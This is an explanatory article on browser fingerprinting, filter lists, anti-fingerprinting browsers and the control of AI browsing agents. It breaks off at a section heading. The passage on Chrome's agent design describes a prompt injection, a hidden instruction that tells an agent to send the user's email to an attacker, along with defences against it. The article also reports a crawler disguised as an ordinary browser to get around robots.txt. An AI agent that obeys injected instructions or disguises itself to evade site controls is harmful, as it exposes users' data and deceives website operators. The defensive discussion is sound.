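# Browser fingerprinting, user-side blocking and the control of AI agents on the web

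## Browser fingerprinting and browsing agents

Browser fingerprinting is a way to recognise a web browser by its technical traits, such as installed fonts, screen size and the exact pixels its graphics system produces. Millions of people may share any one of these traits, but a combination of a dozen or more can be unique to one browser. A website that records the combination can recognise that browser when it returns, without having stored anything in it. Trackers use this to follow people from site to site, including people who delete their cookies.

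Users and browser makers have pushed back against fingerprinting for more than a decade. Filter lists are shared sets of rules that specify which tracking requests or scripts a browser should block. Anti-fingerprinting browsers change the traits they report to websites. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) lists Brave, Firefox and Safari among the browsers that mask, blur or coarsen these traits.

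A browsing agent is an AI system that operates web pages to carry out a user's task, such as comparing flights and booking one. Users want agents to stay off certain sites and not spend money unasked. Website operators want to decide which automated visitors to admit and what they may do there. People who work on the problem disagree about whether control should come from blocking software on the user's side, detection by websites, cryptographic signatures that agents attach to their requests, or anonymous tokens that prove good standing. The disagreement reflects a worry that identifying agents would make their users easier to track.

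### How a website collects a fingerprint

Websites usually track users with cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and that the browser sends back on later visits. Users can inspect, block or delete them. A website that uses fingerprinting measures the browser afresh on each visit and compares the result with its own records, so it doesn't need to store anything in the browser. In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley likened a sufficiently distinctive fingerprint to a cookie that the user cannot delete except by changing the browser's configuration enough to break the match. He noted that fingerprinting is also harder for investigators to detect, because it leaves no lasting mark on the user's computer.

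A browser sends some information about itself and its user before any script runs. Every page request carries headers, short lines of text that help the server choose a suitable reply. One, the User-Agent string, names the browser, its version and the operating system. Others list the user's preferred languages and the file types and compression formats the browser accepts. The server also receives the IP address to which it sends the page. *What this page learned about you*, a demonstration site by Session Context, shows all this to visitors who have turned off JavaScript, the language in which web pages run scripts. Its style sheet also contains a rule that applies only when scripting is off, so the server records that setting too.

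Scripts add the more revealing traits. A script can read the screen resolution and time zone directly, but it has to infer which fonts are installed. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, describe the usual method, in which the script places a line of text on the page in a particular font and measures the box around it. If the font is missing, the browser substitutes a fallback font, and the box usually comes out a different size. The method fails where two fonts have identical dimensions, as Times New Roman and the free font Tinos do, so the researchers tested each of 66 fonts against three fallbacks, for 198 measurements per visitor.

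Canvas fingerprinting uses the part of a web page on which scripts can draw. The same drawing instructions produce slightly different pixels on different machines, depending on the browser, the operating system and the fonts. Gómez-Boix and colleagues wrote a script that drew two lines of Swedish text containing most of the alphabet. One line used a font with an invented name, which forced the browser to pick a fallback. The script then drew emoji, sine and cosine curves, and ellipses with different levels of transparency. The finished image serves as the trait, and a difference of a few pixels can distinguish two machines.

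Audio fingerprinting works the same way. A script has the browser synthesise a short sound, which need not reach the speakers, and reads back the resulting numbers. Browsers and processors do the arithmetic slightly differently, which changes the last decimal places. None of these measurements triggers a permission prompt.

### Identifying information in bits

Researchers measure in bits how much a trait helps identify a browser. A trait that a share *p* of all browsers have carries −log2(*p*) bits of identifying information, so a trait that half of them have carries one bit and a trait that a quarter have carries two. Each bit halves the number of browsers that could match. About 33 bits would pick out one person on earth.

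In a hypothetical example, 1 browser in 8 runs a particular version of an operating system, 1 in 32 has a certain font, and 1 in 1,024 produces a particular canvas image. These traits carry 3, 5 and 10 bits of identifying information. If the traits are independent, the bits add up to 18, and 1 browser in 262,144 has all three. Among 5 million visitors to a website, about 19 would then be expected to have all three. Those 19 form an anonymity set, the group of users who look the same to an observer. A browser is unique if it is the only one in its set.

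Real traits are rarely independent. Suppose that the font in the example comes only with that version of the operating system. Among browsers running the system, 1 in 4 then has the font, so an observer who already knows the system gains 2 bits from the font instead of 5. The total drops to 15 bits, or 1 browser in 32,768, and the anonymity set grows from 19 to about 153. Adding up the bits for each trait can therefore greatly overstate the total. Session Context sums the average bits an earlier study measured for each of 14 traits and gets 63, enough to pick one browser out of some 7 quintillion, a figure the page itself calls absurd. The sum is too high because the traits overlap. For instance, a machine with an Apple screen probably has Apple fonts and an Apple graphics chip too.

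Correlation between traits lowers the average identifying information in a fingerprint, but it can make an individual browser easier to recognise. Eckersley found 378 browsers whose User-Agent string named an iPhone while their plugin list included Flash, a media player that the iPhone did not support. Each trait was common, but the combination was very rare, so the disguise made these browsers easier to recognise. Switching scripts off can have the same effect. An example page from *My browser fingerprint* on AmIUnique, a public test site that researchers run, shows a browser with scripting off. Only 1.44% of the browsers in the database had this setting, which gives about 6 bits of identifying information. The browser's headers and missing script data were enough to make it unique among 4,543,235 fingerprints.

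A fingerprint also does not have to be unique to be useful to a tracker. Eckersley estimated that a fingerprint with 15 to 20 bits of identifying information would almost always identify a browser if the tracker had its IP address, or even just the network it came from. If a user deletes a cookie and returns from the same connection, the tracker therefore has a good chance of linking the new cookie to the old one.

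### How many browsers are unique

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, found that the User-Agent string alone carried about 10.5 bits on average, so only one in 1,500 other users would share a given person's string. Eckersley then made the first large public measurement of browser fingerprints through a site called Panopticlick, which collected eight kinds of measurement from people who came to test their browsers. Between 27 January and 15 February 2010, it gathered 470,161 fingerprints. Of these, 83.6% were unique, rising to 94.2% among browsers with Flash or Java. The whole distribution carried at least 18.1 bits, so a browser picked at random would at best share its fingerprint with one in 286,777 others.

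Fingerprints changed often, but this did not reliably protect people from tracking. Among 8,833 users who accepted cookies and came back after more than a day, 37.4% had a different fingerprint at least once. Eckersley wrote a simple algorithm to match new fingerprints with old ones, and it guessed correctly 99.1% of the time, with a false positive rate under 1%.

Eight years later Gómez-Boix and colleagues found a much lower share of unique fingerprints, 33.6%. They put their script on a weather page and a political news page of one of the 15 most popular French websites and collected 2,067,942 fingerprints of 17 traits each from December 2016 to June 2017. The unique share was 35.7% on desktop and laptop computers and 18.5% on mobile devices. Phones come in fewer configurations, and about 59% of mobile fingerprints belonged to groups of more than 50 identical fingerprints, compared with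 about 8% on computers.

The two results differ for several reasons. Panopticlick attracted people who cared about privacy and who may have changed their settings, while the French pages drew a general audience. The French sample was also larger, and every additional browser is another chance of a match. Gómez-Boix and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by cutting their data down to the size of AmIUnique's first study, in which 89.4% of 118,934 fingerprints had been unique. In the smaller samples, 56% of computers and 29% of mobile devices were unique, or roughly 53% overall. Sample size therefore explains perhaps a third of the gap between 89.4% and 33.6%. Part of the remaining gap comes from studying a single country, since 98% of the French visitors shared a time zone, which made that trait almost useless for telling them apart. Another part comes from the decline of plugins,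 add-on programs such as Flash that once differed greatly from machine to machine. When the researchers simulated a web in which all computers had the same plugins, the share of computers that were unique fell from 35.7% to 16.5%.

The table compares average bits per trait in the AmIUnique study and the French one, with the changes that Session Context has noted since.

| Trait | AmIUnique sample | French sample | Since then |
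|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | 11.1 | 9.5 | Almost worthless, as browsers now report a fixed list |
| User-Agent string | 9.8 | 7.2 | Weaker, as Chrome and Safari have frozen most of it |
| Fonts | 8.4 | 6.9 | Weaker, as measuring text finds fewer fonts than Flash did |
| Canvas | 8.3 | 8.5 | Still strong in Chrome; Firefox and Safari add random variation |
| Language | 5.9 | 2.7 | Unchanged |
| Screen | 4.9 | 4.8 | Unchanged |
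| Time zone | 3.3 | 0.2 | Unchanged |

The French result is not reassuring for everyone. The researchers took fingerprints from anonymity sets of more than 50 and changed one trait (the language list, plugins, fonts or time zone) to another plausible value. On computers, more than 85% of those fingerprints became unique. A user whose fingerprint matches many others can therefore lose that protection by adding Spanish to the browser's languages. The French sample also included only visitors who had consented to cookies, so it leaves out the most guarded users. A fingerprint alone probably identifies a minority of ordinary users and becomes much more powerful when combined with an IP address or a login.

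### What a browsing agent is

A browsing agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model, usually a large language model, receives a representation of the current page and produces the next step. The harness is the software that turns that step into clicks, keystrokes and page loads, then feeds the new state of the page back to the model, repeating until the task is done. OpenAI describes CUA, an early model of this kind, as working through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, and stopping for the user at sensitive points such as entering login details or answering a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

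The harness may send the model a screenshot of the page or its underlying code, a structured tree of buttons, links and text fields. Zhao (2025), in *Browser for Agent to Access Web Context*, a set of slides from Microsoft's Edge browser team, argues that neither should be the main route in the long run. According to Zhao, a page's layout and code do not reliably convey what its parts mean, processing them is slow and expensive, and the same task may run differently each time. Zhao attributes these problems to the assumption, built into today's web, that visitors are human.

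Websites have long had automated visitors, but many of them identified themselves. When the crawler from Common Crawl, a web archiving project, visited AmIUnique's test page, its User-Agent string included its name, CCBot, and an address for more information. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) describes browsing agents as difficult to detect because they typically operate real browsers and do everyday things in them. Some evidence may remain in the behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of typing, scrolling, clicking and timing that reveals who or what is operating the browser.

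What a website receives depends heavily on where the browser runs. Some agents work on the user's own machine. Google Chrome's auto browse feature carries out multi-step tasks in the browser, and on 4 December 2026 Google extended it to a cheaper subscription tier in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, announced in July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), has a built-in desktop browser and a Chrome extension, and it can also click and type in other programs on the computer. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) compares that last ability to Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Even when an agent works on the user's machine, the model generally runs on the provider's servers. But the pages load on the user's machine,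 so a website receives the fingerprint and IP address of an ordinary customer, and an agent that works in the user's everyday browser also sends the user's cookies.

Other agents browse from the provider's cloud. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that OpenAI's Dots, which appeared in September 2026, each have their own cloud computer and browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes Muse, from the same month, as running on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, quotes the company as saying that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. A website that such an agent visits receives the traits of a machine in a data centre, which may closely resemble the machines of the provider's other customers. That could hide the user in a large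 anonymity set, at least until the agent logs in. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, describes a cloud browser, added to ChatGPT Work in August, that can use sites behind a login without revealing the password to the model, though the website still learns whose account it is.

Individuals as well as companies can provide agents. Browser Use and Skyvern, two open-source projects cited in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), let anyone with some technical skill connect a model to a browser and change the harness freely.

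Many of these products can also skip the browser. ChatGPT Work uses plugins to connect to email, calendars, Slack and customer databases, and Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps this way. The agent then exchanges data directly with the service, using access the user has granted to an account. No page loads, so there are no fonts to measure and no tracking scripts to block. The service can identify the account because the connection depends on it. Fingerprinting and its countermeasures therefore apply to only part of what a personal agent does in late 2026, and the same agent may switch between the browser and direct connections within one task.

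### Who observes and who defends

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket. An advertising script on the railway's site may fingerprint the browser. The railway may want to know whether a person or a program is clicking, since programs could buy up the cheap seats. The user wants the agent to ask before it pays.

When advertisers use fingerprinting, the website and its partners observe the user, who benefits from looking like as many other people as possible. Developers built filter lists and anti-fingerprinting browsers to protect users from this tracking, which does not involve controlling AI agents.

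The railway is interested in site-side control, a limit that the website enforces on agents visiting it. The website again observes its visitors, but the aim is to recognise the agent or its provider, and the user's identity may not matter. An agent that the railway welcomes has good reason to be recognisable, while one that is likely to be refused has a reason to pass for a person.

The request to ask before paying is a form of user-side control, in which software that the user runs or chooses limits the user's own agent. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reports that auto browse asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions. OpenAI's Custom Rules for Dots can require approval for an action or block it, and Keverenge adds that some jobs, such as changing a password, are always left to the user. Another form is a site list, which names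 the websites that an agent may or may not visit or act on. Unlike an ad blocker, which runs on the user's own machine, the limits on a cloud agent take effect on the provider's machines, so the user has to trust the provider to apply them.

User-side control can work without giving the website any information because every action the agent takes already passes through the harness. Site-side control needs a signal that the agent supplies or the website extracts from it. What the signal reveals about the user depends on its linkability, the degree to which an observer can tell that two visits came from the same user or agent. A signal that identifies only the provider doesn't distinguish the user from the provider's other customers. A fixed number for each agent would let websites link its visits much as a cookie does, except that the user could not delete it.

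## The case for blocking on the user's side

Supporters of user-side control want the user's software to decide what websites learn and what an agent may do. Brave, Mozilla and the Tor Project build browsers on this principle, and volunteers maintain the filter lists that many blockers share. Supporters argue that limits set in the user's software work without cooperation from websites or advertisers. For example, a tracker can't run a fingerprinting script if the browser never fetches it.

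Privacy headers, the alternative to blocking on the user's side, rely on websites to comply. Firefox can send a Global Privacy Control header with its requests to signal that the visitor does not want their data sold or shared. According to Mozilla's *Privacy Capabilities Overview*, a reference page on Firefox's settings, the browser sends this header by default only in private windows, and the older Do Not Track header is off by default. A website may honour these headers by choice or because a law requires it, but one that ignores them collects the same data as before.

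A newly installed blocker also takes effect on the next page the user opens, while an agreement among websites, advertisers and standards bodies can take years. If a browser maker turns the protection on for everyone, it covers people who have never heard of fingerprinting.

Users can change the settings of software on their side or replace it, though in practice its makers decide a good deal. Adblock Plus, a popular blocking extension, starts new users with a main list that blocks ads, a list that targets sites that get around blockers, and a list called Acceptable Ads, which lets some advertising through. Many users will never open the settings page where they could change these defaults. Supporters of user-side blocking care that users are free to do so without asking any website.

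### How a filter list works

A web page usually consists of many files. A railway's ticket page might load images from the railway's own server, a payment form from a bank and a measuring script from a tracking company. The browser sends a separate request for each file, and a blocker checks each request against its filter list before the request leaves the machine.

Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* explains the notation that EasyPrivacy and many other lists use. Suppose that a tracking company serves its fingerprinting script from the invented domain `metrics.example`. A list author could write this rule:

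`||metrics.example^$script,third-party`

The part before the dollar sign is a pattern for the address. The two vertical bars tie the pattern to the beginning of a domain name, so it covers `metrics.example` and all its subdomains. The caret stands for a separator, such as a slash, a colon or the end of the address, but not a letter, digit, hyphen or dot. The first option after the dollar sign restricts the rule to scripts, and the second restricts it to requests to a domain other than the page's own.

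When the user opens the ticket page on `railway.example`, the page's code includes a request for `cdn.metrics.example/fp.js`. The pattern matches because the address contains `metrics.example` after the subdomain `cdn` and before a slash. Both options match too, because the file is a script and comes from a different domain than the page. The blocker finds no exception and cancels the request. The tracking company receives no headers or IP address from this request, and its script never runs.

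Small differences in the request change the outcome, as the table shows for other files that the same page might request.

| Request from the ticket page | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Script at `metrics.example:8000/fp.js` | Blocked | The colon is a separator |
| Script at `metrics.example.test/fp.js` | Allowed | A dot follows the name, and a dot is not a separator |
| Script at `badmetrics.example/fp.js` | Allowed | The pattern must begin where a part of the domain name begins |
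| Image at `metrics.example/logo.png` | Allowed | The rule covers only scripts |
| Script at `railway.example/fp.js` | Allowed | The address is the railway's own |

The last row matters to trackers, since a script that moves to the website's own address needs a new rule.

Exceptions use the same notation with two @ signs in front. If the railway's seat map depended on another script from the tracking company, a list author could add `@@||metrics.example/seatmap.js$script,domain=railway.example`. An exception overrides every blocking rule that matches the same request. This one would let the seat-map script load only on the railway's site, and the fingerprinting script would stay blocked there.

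List authors need exceptions because broad patterns also block harmless files. In an example from Adblock Plus, the rule `adv` also blocks a page named advice.html. Even when a rule blocks the right file, the website's own code may stop working without the blocked script. In such cases, a rule can make the blocker answer the request itself with a valid but empty script.

Some rules act on the page after it has loaded. Hiding rules remove advertisements that are part of the page's own code and so have no separate request to block. Other rules run small scripts in the page or add headers to requests. Because a rule that adds headers could be misused, Adblock Plus accepts it only from the user or from lists that the company has reviewed. Subscribing to a filter list gives the people who write it some power over the browser, and this restriction limits that power.

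Four people who go by Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718 maintain EasyList's filter lists, with help from a community forum. The main list, also called EasyList, removes advertisements, and EasyPrivacy covers tracking scripts and other information collectors. Users can report trackers that the lists miss or sites that a rule has broken. Once the maintainers correct a list, subscribers receive the change when their blockers next download it, so one person's report can protect everyone who uses that list. EasyList names Adblock Plus, uBlock Origin, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi among the extensions and browsers that use its lists.

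Browsers may also combine lists or choose simpler ones. WebKit's *Private Browsing 2.0* explains that, in private windows, Apple's Safari blocks an address only if both EasyPrivacy and the search company DuckDuckGo classify it as a tracker. Requiring agreement reduces the risk of breaking sites but lets through trackers that only one source has found. Firefox uses lists from Disconnect, a privacy company, that sort whole domains by purpose, such as tracking, fingerprinting or mining cryptocurrency. A domain list is easier to maintain than thousands of patterns, but it cannot separate a company's fingerprinting script from a useful file at the same domain, so Mozilla sometimes has to make exceptions. In private windows, Firefox also exempts listed domains that carry an anti-fraud label.

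### Making users look alike

A filter list works only against trackers that its maintainers have found. Some websites merge fingerprinting with code that the page needs, and a browser can't block that code without breaking the page. Browser makers therefore also change what scripts can read.

Tor Browser makes its users look alike. It routes traffic through several volunteer-run servers to hide the user's IP address, but hiding it would achieve little if the browser had a unique fingerprint. Tor Project's *How Tor Browser protects you against browser fingerprinting* explains that the developers cannot make all users identical, so they try to sort users into a few large groups for each trait.

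Tor Browser opens with a page area rounded to a multiple of 200 by 100 pixels. If the user enlarges the window, the browser adds margins around the page to keep its measured size close to one of a few standard values. Mozilla developed this technique, called letterboxing. Tor Browser also restricts which fonts a page can detect, blocks scripts from reading back canvas images, and limits language requests to a small set.

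The browser treats operating systems similarly. Every Windows machine reports Windows 10, every Mac reports OS X 10.15, every Android device reports Android 10, and everything else reports Linux. The Tor Project rejects some users' suggestion that everyone report Windows to create a single larger group, because fonts and other features can still reveal the real system. A Mac that reported Windows would then stand out, like Eckersley's iPhones with Flash. The Tor Project adds that inconsistent values can lead websites to mistake the visitor for a bot.

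Although the software is meant to give users control, they cannot choose which system they report, because each additional option would divide them into smaller groups. One user's anonymity depends on the choices of all the others, so a browser with many privacy settings can make many of its users distinguishable.

In mid-2026 the stable version of Tor Browser was in the 15.0 series, which Tor Project's *New Release* describes as built on Firefox's long-term support version 140. The 16.0 series was still in testing in late August, according to Tor Project's *New Alpha Release*, which advises people who need strong anonymity to stay with the stable version.

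### Making each visit look different

Brave relies mainly on randomisation. It makes a user look different to every website and in each new session, so a tracker has no stable value to match. The company calls this farbling and described the design in 2020 in *Fingerprinting defenses 2.0*.

Each time Brave starts, it generates a secret random number. It uses a cryptographic function to combine that number with the domain of the site the user is visiting, which produces a seed for that site. The seed determines how the browser changes canvas images, audio samples and other outputs. The changes are too small for a person to notice, but they alter the fingerprint that a script computes.

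Suppose the railway and a newspaper both embed a script from the same tracker. The script gets a different canvas fingerprint on each site, because Brave bases the seed on the site in the address bar, not on the tracker's domain. The tracker can't tell from the two images that one person visited both sites. If the script repeats the measurement on the railway's site, it gets the same image until the browser restarts, so it can't remove the noise by averaging many readings.

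Averaging many readings is a serious threat to any defence that adds fresh noise to each one. In Safari, a script could once play a single audio sample in a loop and collect many noisy copies to average. WebKit's engineers dealt with this in version 17.5 by applying the same noise to the same values within a piece of audio. They also switched from uniform noise, which spreads evenly between two fixed limits, to normal noise, which follows a bell curve.

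The shape of the noise affects how quickly a script can recover the true value from independent readings. With uniform noise, the script can take the midpoint between the highest and lowest readings, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* readings. With normal noise, the best estimate is the average, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. To make its estimate ten times as accurate, the script would need about ten times as many readings with uniform noise and a hundred times as many with normal noise.

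Brave's developers expected that a determined attacker targeting one person could get around the standard level of protection, because it only slightly changes the browser's real values. They aimed to defeat trackers that follow millions of people and cannot spend much effort on each, and they recommended Tor Browser to people who face targeted attacks. The 2020 design also included a maximum level that returned random values unrelated to the real ones but was more likely to break websites.

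Brave now combines randomisation with uniform values. A script can often read the exact model of the graphics chip from a browser, and because the model rarely changes, it is useful for tracking. In a small crawl of top websites, most sites that used the relevant functions did so only to fingerprint visitors, according to Sahib's *Brave improves protections against GPU fingerprinting*. Brave 1.93 returns the same generic chip name for every user and adds randomness to the list of supported graphics features. The company began turning this on for desktop and Android users on 13 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Brave cuts three GPU fingerprinting signals in version 1.93 by default* (2026).

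The two approaches fail in different circumstances. Looking like other users helps only on sites those users also visit. WebKit's engineers give the example of a browser set to American English, which blends in on most sites but may belong to a very small group on an Icelandic government site. Randomising the browser's other traits can keep the Icelandic site from linking this visit to the user's visits to other sites, or to visits made before the user cleared the site's data. But the site may still be able to distinguish the user from its other visitors during the current visit. The engineers think browsers generally cannot solve this problem, because a browser cannot tell who else visits a given site.

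### Revealing less to scripts

Firefox and Safari take a less drastic approach than Tor Browser. They reduce the detail in the most revealing traits and try to keep ordinary websites working. For example, according to Mozilla's *Firefox's protection against fingerprinting*, Firefox reports either four or eight processor cores, whatever the real number. It reports a touchscreen as supporting zero, one or five simultaneous touches. It also ignores fonts the user has added to the system's standard set, and it adds noise to a canvas image when a script reads the image back.

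Reporting coarser values makes more users look alike. Suppose that 30% of a browser's users have four processor cores, 30% have eight, 20% have twelve and 20% have sixteen. An observer who learns that a machine has sixteen cores gains about 2.3 bits of identifying information. If the browser reports every number above four as eight, the same machine falls into a group containing 70% of users, and the observer gains only about 0.5 bits. The reported value still shows roughly how powerful the machine is, which a website may need in order to run a demanding program smoothly.

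Mozilla leaves some revealing traits unchanged because websites have good reasons to use them. Calendars and conferencing tools, for example, need the real time zone, according to Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections*. Even the milder changes may cause characters from some languages to appear as empty squares, video effects to malfunction, and sites that do heavy calculations to run more slowly. Users can turn off the protection for a single site that fails. Firefox 152 added an option in private windows to lower tracking protection temporarily in the current tab, so that people with a broken page would not switch it off everywhere.

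Firefox introduced these measures in stages. Firefox 145 completed a set of them in November 2025 for private windows and for Strict mode, which users must turn on. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, estimated that the protections cut the share of users with a unique fingerprint by almost half. In the second quarter of 2026, Firefox 151 extended the protections for canvas, touchscreens and available screen area to all users, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Mozilla expected this step to reduce the share of Mac users with a unique fingerprint by more than 20%.

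Safari's strongest protection adds noise to canvas, graphics and audio readings. It also replaces some screen measurements with fixed values. A script that reads the browser window's position on the screen always gets the top left corner, and one that reads the screen's size gets the size of the page area instead. Apple turned this protection on for private windows in Safari 17 and let users extend it to all browsing.

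9to5Mac's *Safari will counter one of the web’s most invasive tracking methods* reported Apple's announcement that Safari 26, released in September 2025, would extend advanced fingerprinting protection to all browsing by default. According to WebKit, the default protection prevents known fingerprinting scripts from reliably reading traits such as screen dimensions, available voices, audio output and canvas images, and from storing long-lived cookies. PPC Land's *Safari 26 tracking changes to impact marketing measurement* explains that blocking whole tracker domains remains a separate, optional setting outside private windows, although marketers had feared that Safari would now do this for everyone.

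### Blocking known fingerprinting scripts

Safari's default protection depends on recognising fingerprinting scripts, but it lets them run. Firefox blocks the scripts on Disconnect's fingerprinting list by default in normal windows. Brave also blocks known harmful scripts. Blocking a script protects against every measurement it might take, including ones the browser's developers have not thought of. Changing the traits that scripts can read protects against unknown scripts, but only for the traits the developers have covered.

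Browsers therefore use lists and altered traits together. If the tracker in the railway example is on the list, Firefox never loads its script. If the tracker moves to a new domain before anyone updates the list, the script runs but gets a noisy canvas and a coarse screen measurement. Apple may also be adding blocking by IP address, which can still recognise a server after its operator has given it a new name. *Safari 27 blocks LinkedIn and Bing ad trackers by IP address* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the analytics engineer Mariusz Brucki found code in the Safari 27 beta in July 2026 that blocks connections to some advertising servers this way.

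### The argument from defaults

Unlike many security measures, resistance to fingerprinting depends on how many other people adopt it, because using it can itself become an identifying trait. Suppose a browser has 10 million users and 2% of them turn on an optional protection that websites can detect. Detecting the setting narrows a visitor down to one of 200,000 people, which gives a website about 5.6 bits of identifying information. The protection leaves the user better off only if it removes more than 5.6 bits from the rest of the fingerprint.

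If the browser turns the same protection on for everyone, the setting reveals only which browser someone uses. The users who care most about privacy also blend in with people who never thought about it. A journalist, for example, becomes harder to distinguish from 10 million other users, most of whom may be shopping or reading the news.

Sahib also argues for user-side blocking on grounds of fairness. He objects to browsers that reserve strong protection for a special mode or for experts who know which setting to change, and he wants privacy to cover people without technical skill. Extensions can fill some gaps, but he warns that they create their own security and privacy problems.

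Defaults also change what website owners have to accommodate. A railway may tell a few thousand people to switch off a setting that breaks its booking form, but if every Safari user has the setting, the railway has to repair the form or lose customers. Browser makers can therefore force changes on websites that individual users could not get by asking. They have to be careful, though, because a default that breaks many popular sites will drive people to another browser, leaving them with less protection than a milder default would have given. Mozilla and Apple both tried their stronger measures in private windows before giving part of them to everyone.

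### Applying the idea to agents

An agent's harness can work much like the browser's blocker, because it can refuse to carry out a step that the model proposes. Supporters of user-side control can therefore claim the same advantages for agents. A user can forbid an agent to spend money without waiting for every online shop to recognise agents, and the rule works even on a site whose operators have never heard of the product.

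Providers already ship several such limits. Some restrict which sites the agent may visit, and others restrict the data it can read or the actions it can take.

Anthropic's browser extension, introduced in August 2025 in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, combined two kinds of site list. Users could grant or withdraw the agent's access to individual websites, and Anthropic blocked whole categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. A blocked category resembles a subscription to a filter list, since somebody else decides what belongs on it. But users can write their own exceptions to a filter list, whereas they can get around a category block only if the provider offers a way to do so.

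Per-site permission can also work in the opposite way to a filter list, by blocking every site the user hasn't approved. An ad blocker has to allow everything except known trackers, because an ordinary page may load files from dozens of domains the user has never heard of. An agent buying a train ticket, however, may need only the railway's site and a timetable. The user can approve just those two, so nobody has to identify every dangerous site in advance. The drawback is that the user has to answer another permission request whenever the task requires a site they didn't expect.

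Confirmation prompts limit what an agent can do without the user's approval. Anthropic's extension asked before high-risk steps such as publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Google set out a similar approach for Chrome in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* in December 2025. Chrome's agent was to seek approval or hand over to the user before completing a purchase or sending a message. It was also to ask before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model could not read. The provider decides which steps need approval, and the user decides whether to approve each one. OpenAI's Custom Rules for Dots also give the user a say in which steps need approval.

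Separating the agent from the user's accounts limits both the data it can see and the actions it can take. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, without their existing logins. It could look up fares but could not read the user's messages or buy a ticket through an account that was already open. A user can achieve much the same with a separate browser profile that has no saved logins, or only the one for the railway account. An agent with its own cloud browser starts out separate until the user logs it in somewhere. Separation limits the damage even from mistakes nobody predicted, but it also rules out many of the tasks people want an agent to do.

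Chrome's design does more to control how data moves between sites. It builds on the origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to keep different sites' data separate. An agent weakens that separation because it may read one site and type into the next. Google was particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions that the model treats as the user's. An attacker might hide a line on a hotel site telling the agent to copy the user's email to the attacker's server.

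For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. The planning model proposes origins, and a separate component that receives no web page content checks whether they are relevant to the task. If the user asks for a train ticket, Chrome might put the timetable site in the first set and the railway's site in the second. An advertisement embedded in the railway's page from a third origin is in neither set, so the browser does not pass its content to the model. The agent also cannot read the user's webmail in another tab unless the user shares it or the task requires it.

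If the timetable site contains a hidden instruction to send the booking details to an unrelated server, the model may try to follow it, but the browser will not let it type into a site outside the permitted set. The instruction could still cause harm on the railway's own site, where the agent has permission to act. To address this, Google described a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the raw web content, so it is harder for a malicious page to influence.

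The table sets out what each of these controls limits and who sets it.

| Control | What it limits | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked categories | Destination | Provider |
| Per-site permission | Destination | User |
| Confirmation before a purchase or message | Action | Provider chooses the triggers, and the user approves each case |
| Custom Rules for Dots | Action | User |
| Logged-out mode or separate profile | Data and action | User |
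| Chrome's origin sets | Data and action, site by site | Chrome, for each task |

These controls differ in how much they depend on a model's judgement. Checking a site against a list is mechanical, like matching a request against `||metrics.example^`, so a persuasive page cannot change the result. Asking before a purchase requires recognising that a click is a purchase, which is easy when the button is labelled "Pay now" and harder when a free trial turns into a subscription. Chrome's origin sets fall in between, because a model helps decide which sites belong in a set and ordinary browser code then enforces the boundary.

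A cautious default protects users who never open the settings, in an agent as in a browser. In Tor Browser, though, unusual settings can make a user easier to identify, because its protection depends on users looking alike. A rule that an agent must ask before every purchase works no matter how many other agents follow it. Users can therefore choose strict or unusual limits for their own agents without standing out, provided that the harness applies those limits without revealing them to websites.

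## The case for websites detecting agents themselves

Limits in the user's harness do little to protect the railway. It can't tell whether an agent on its booking page has been told to ask before paying or to buy up every cheap seat, because those instructions stay inside the harness. Companies that sell bot protection and researchers who build detectors argue that a website has to recognise agents from evidence it collects itself.

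The main premise of the case for detection is that agents identify themselves only if their operators choose to. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid, but nothing forces them to obey it. *Whose Agent Are You?* cites several studies in which AI crawlers often ignored these files. It also cites a report by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, that the AI search company Perplexity got around them by presenting its crawler as an ordinary browser. Agents can also sign their requests cryptographically, but Wang points out that malicious operators can leave the signature off and that several well-known agents do not sign their requests.

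The number of automated visitors makes the problem more urgent. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare gave its view of the consequences in a November position paper, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports the company's view that websites plan their capacity and earn money on the assumption that visitors get tired and do one thing at a time. Agents don't get tired and can do many things at once, and websites bear the cost when a customer disputes an agent's purchase or an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the advertisements.

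Websites could once turn away visitors using an intermediary, such as a VPN, and ask them to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents, because a shop would be refusing most of its customers. A website would then need detection mainly to tell agents apart and treat them differently. In the long run Cloudflare, a leading seller of detection, wants agents to prove who they are, so it does not expect detection to be enough.

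### What a website can observe

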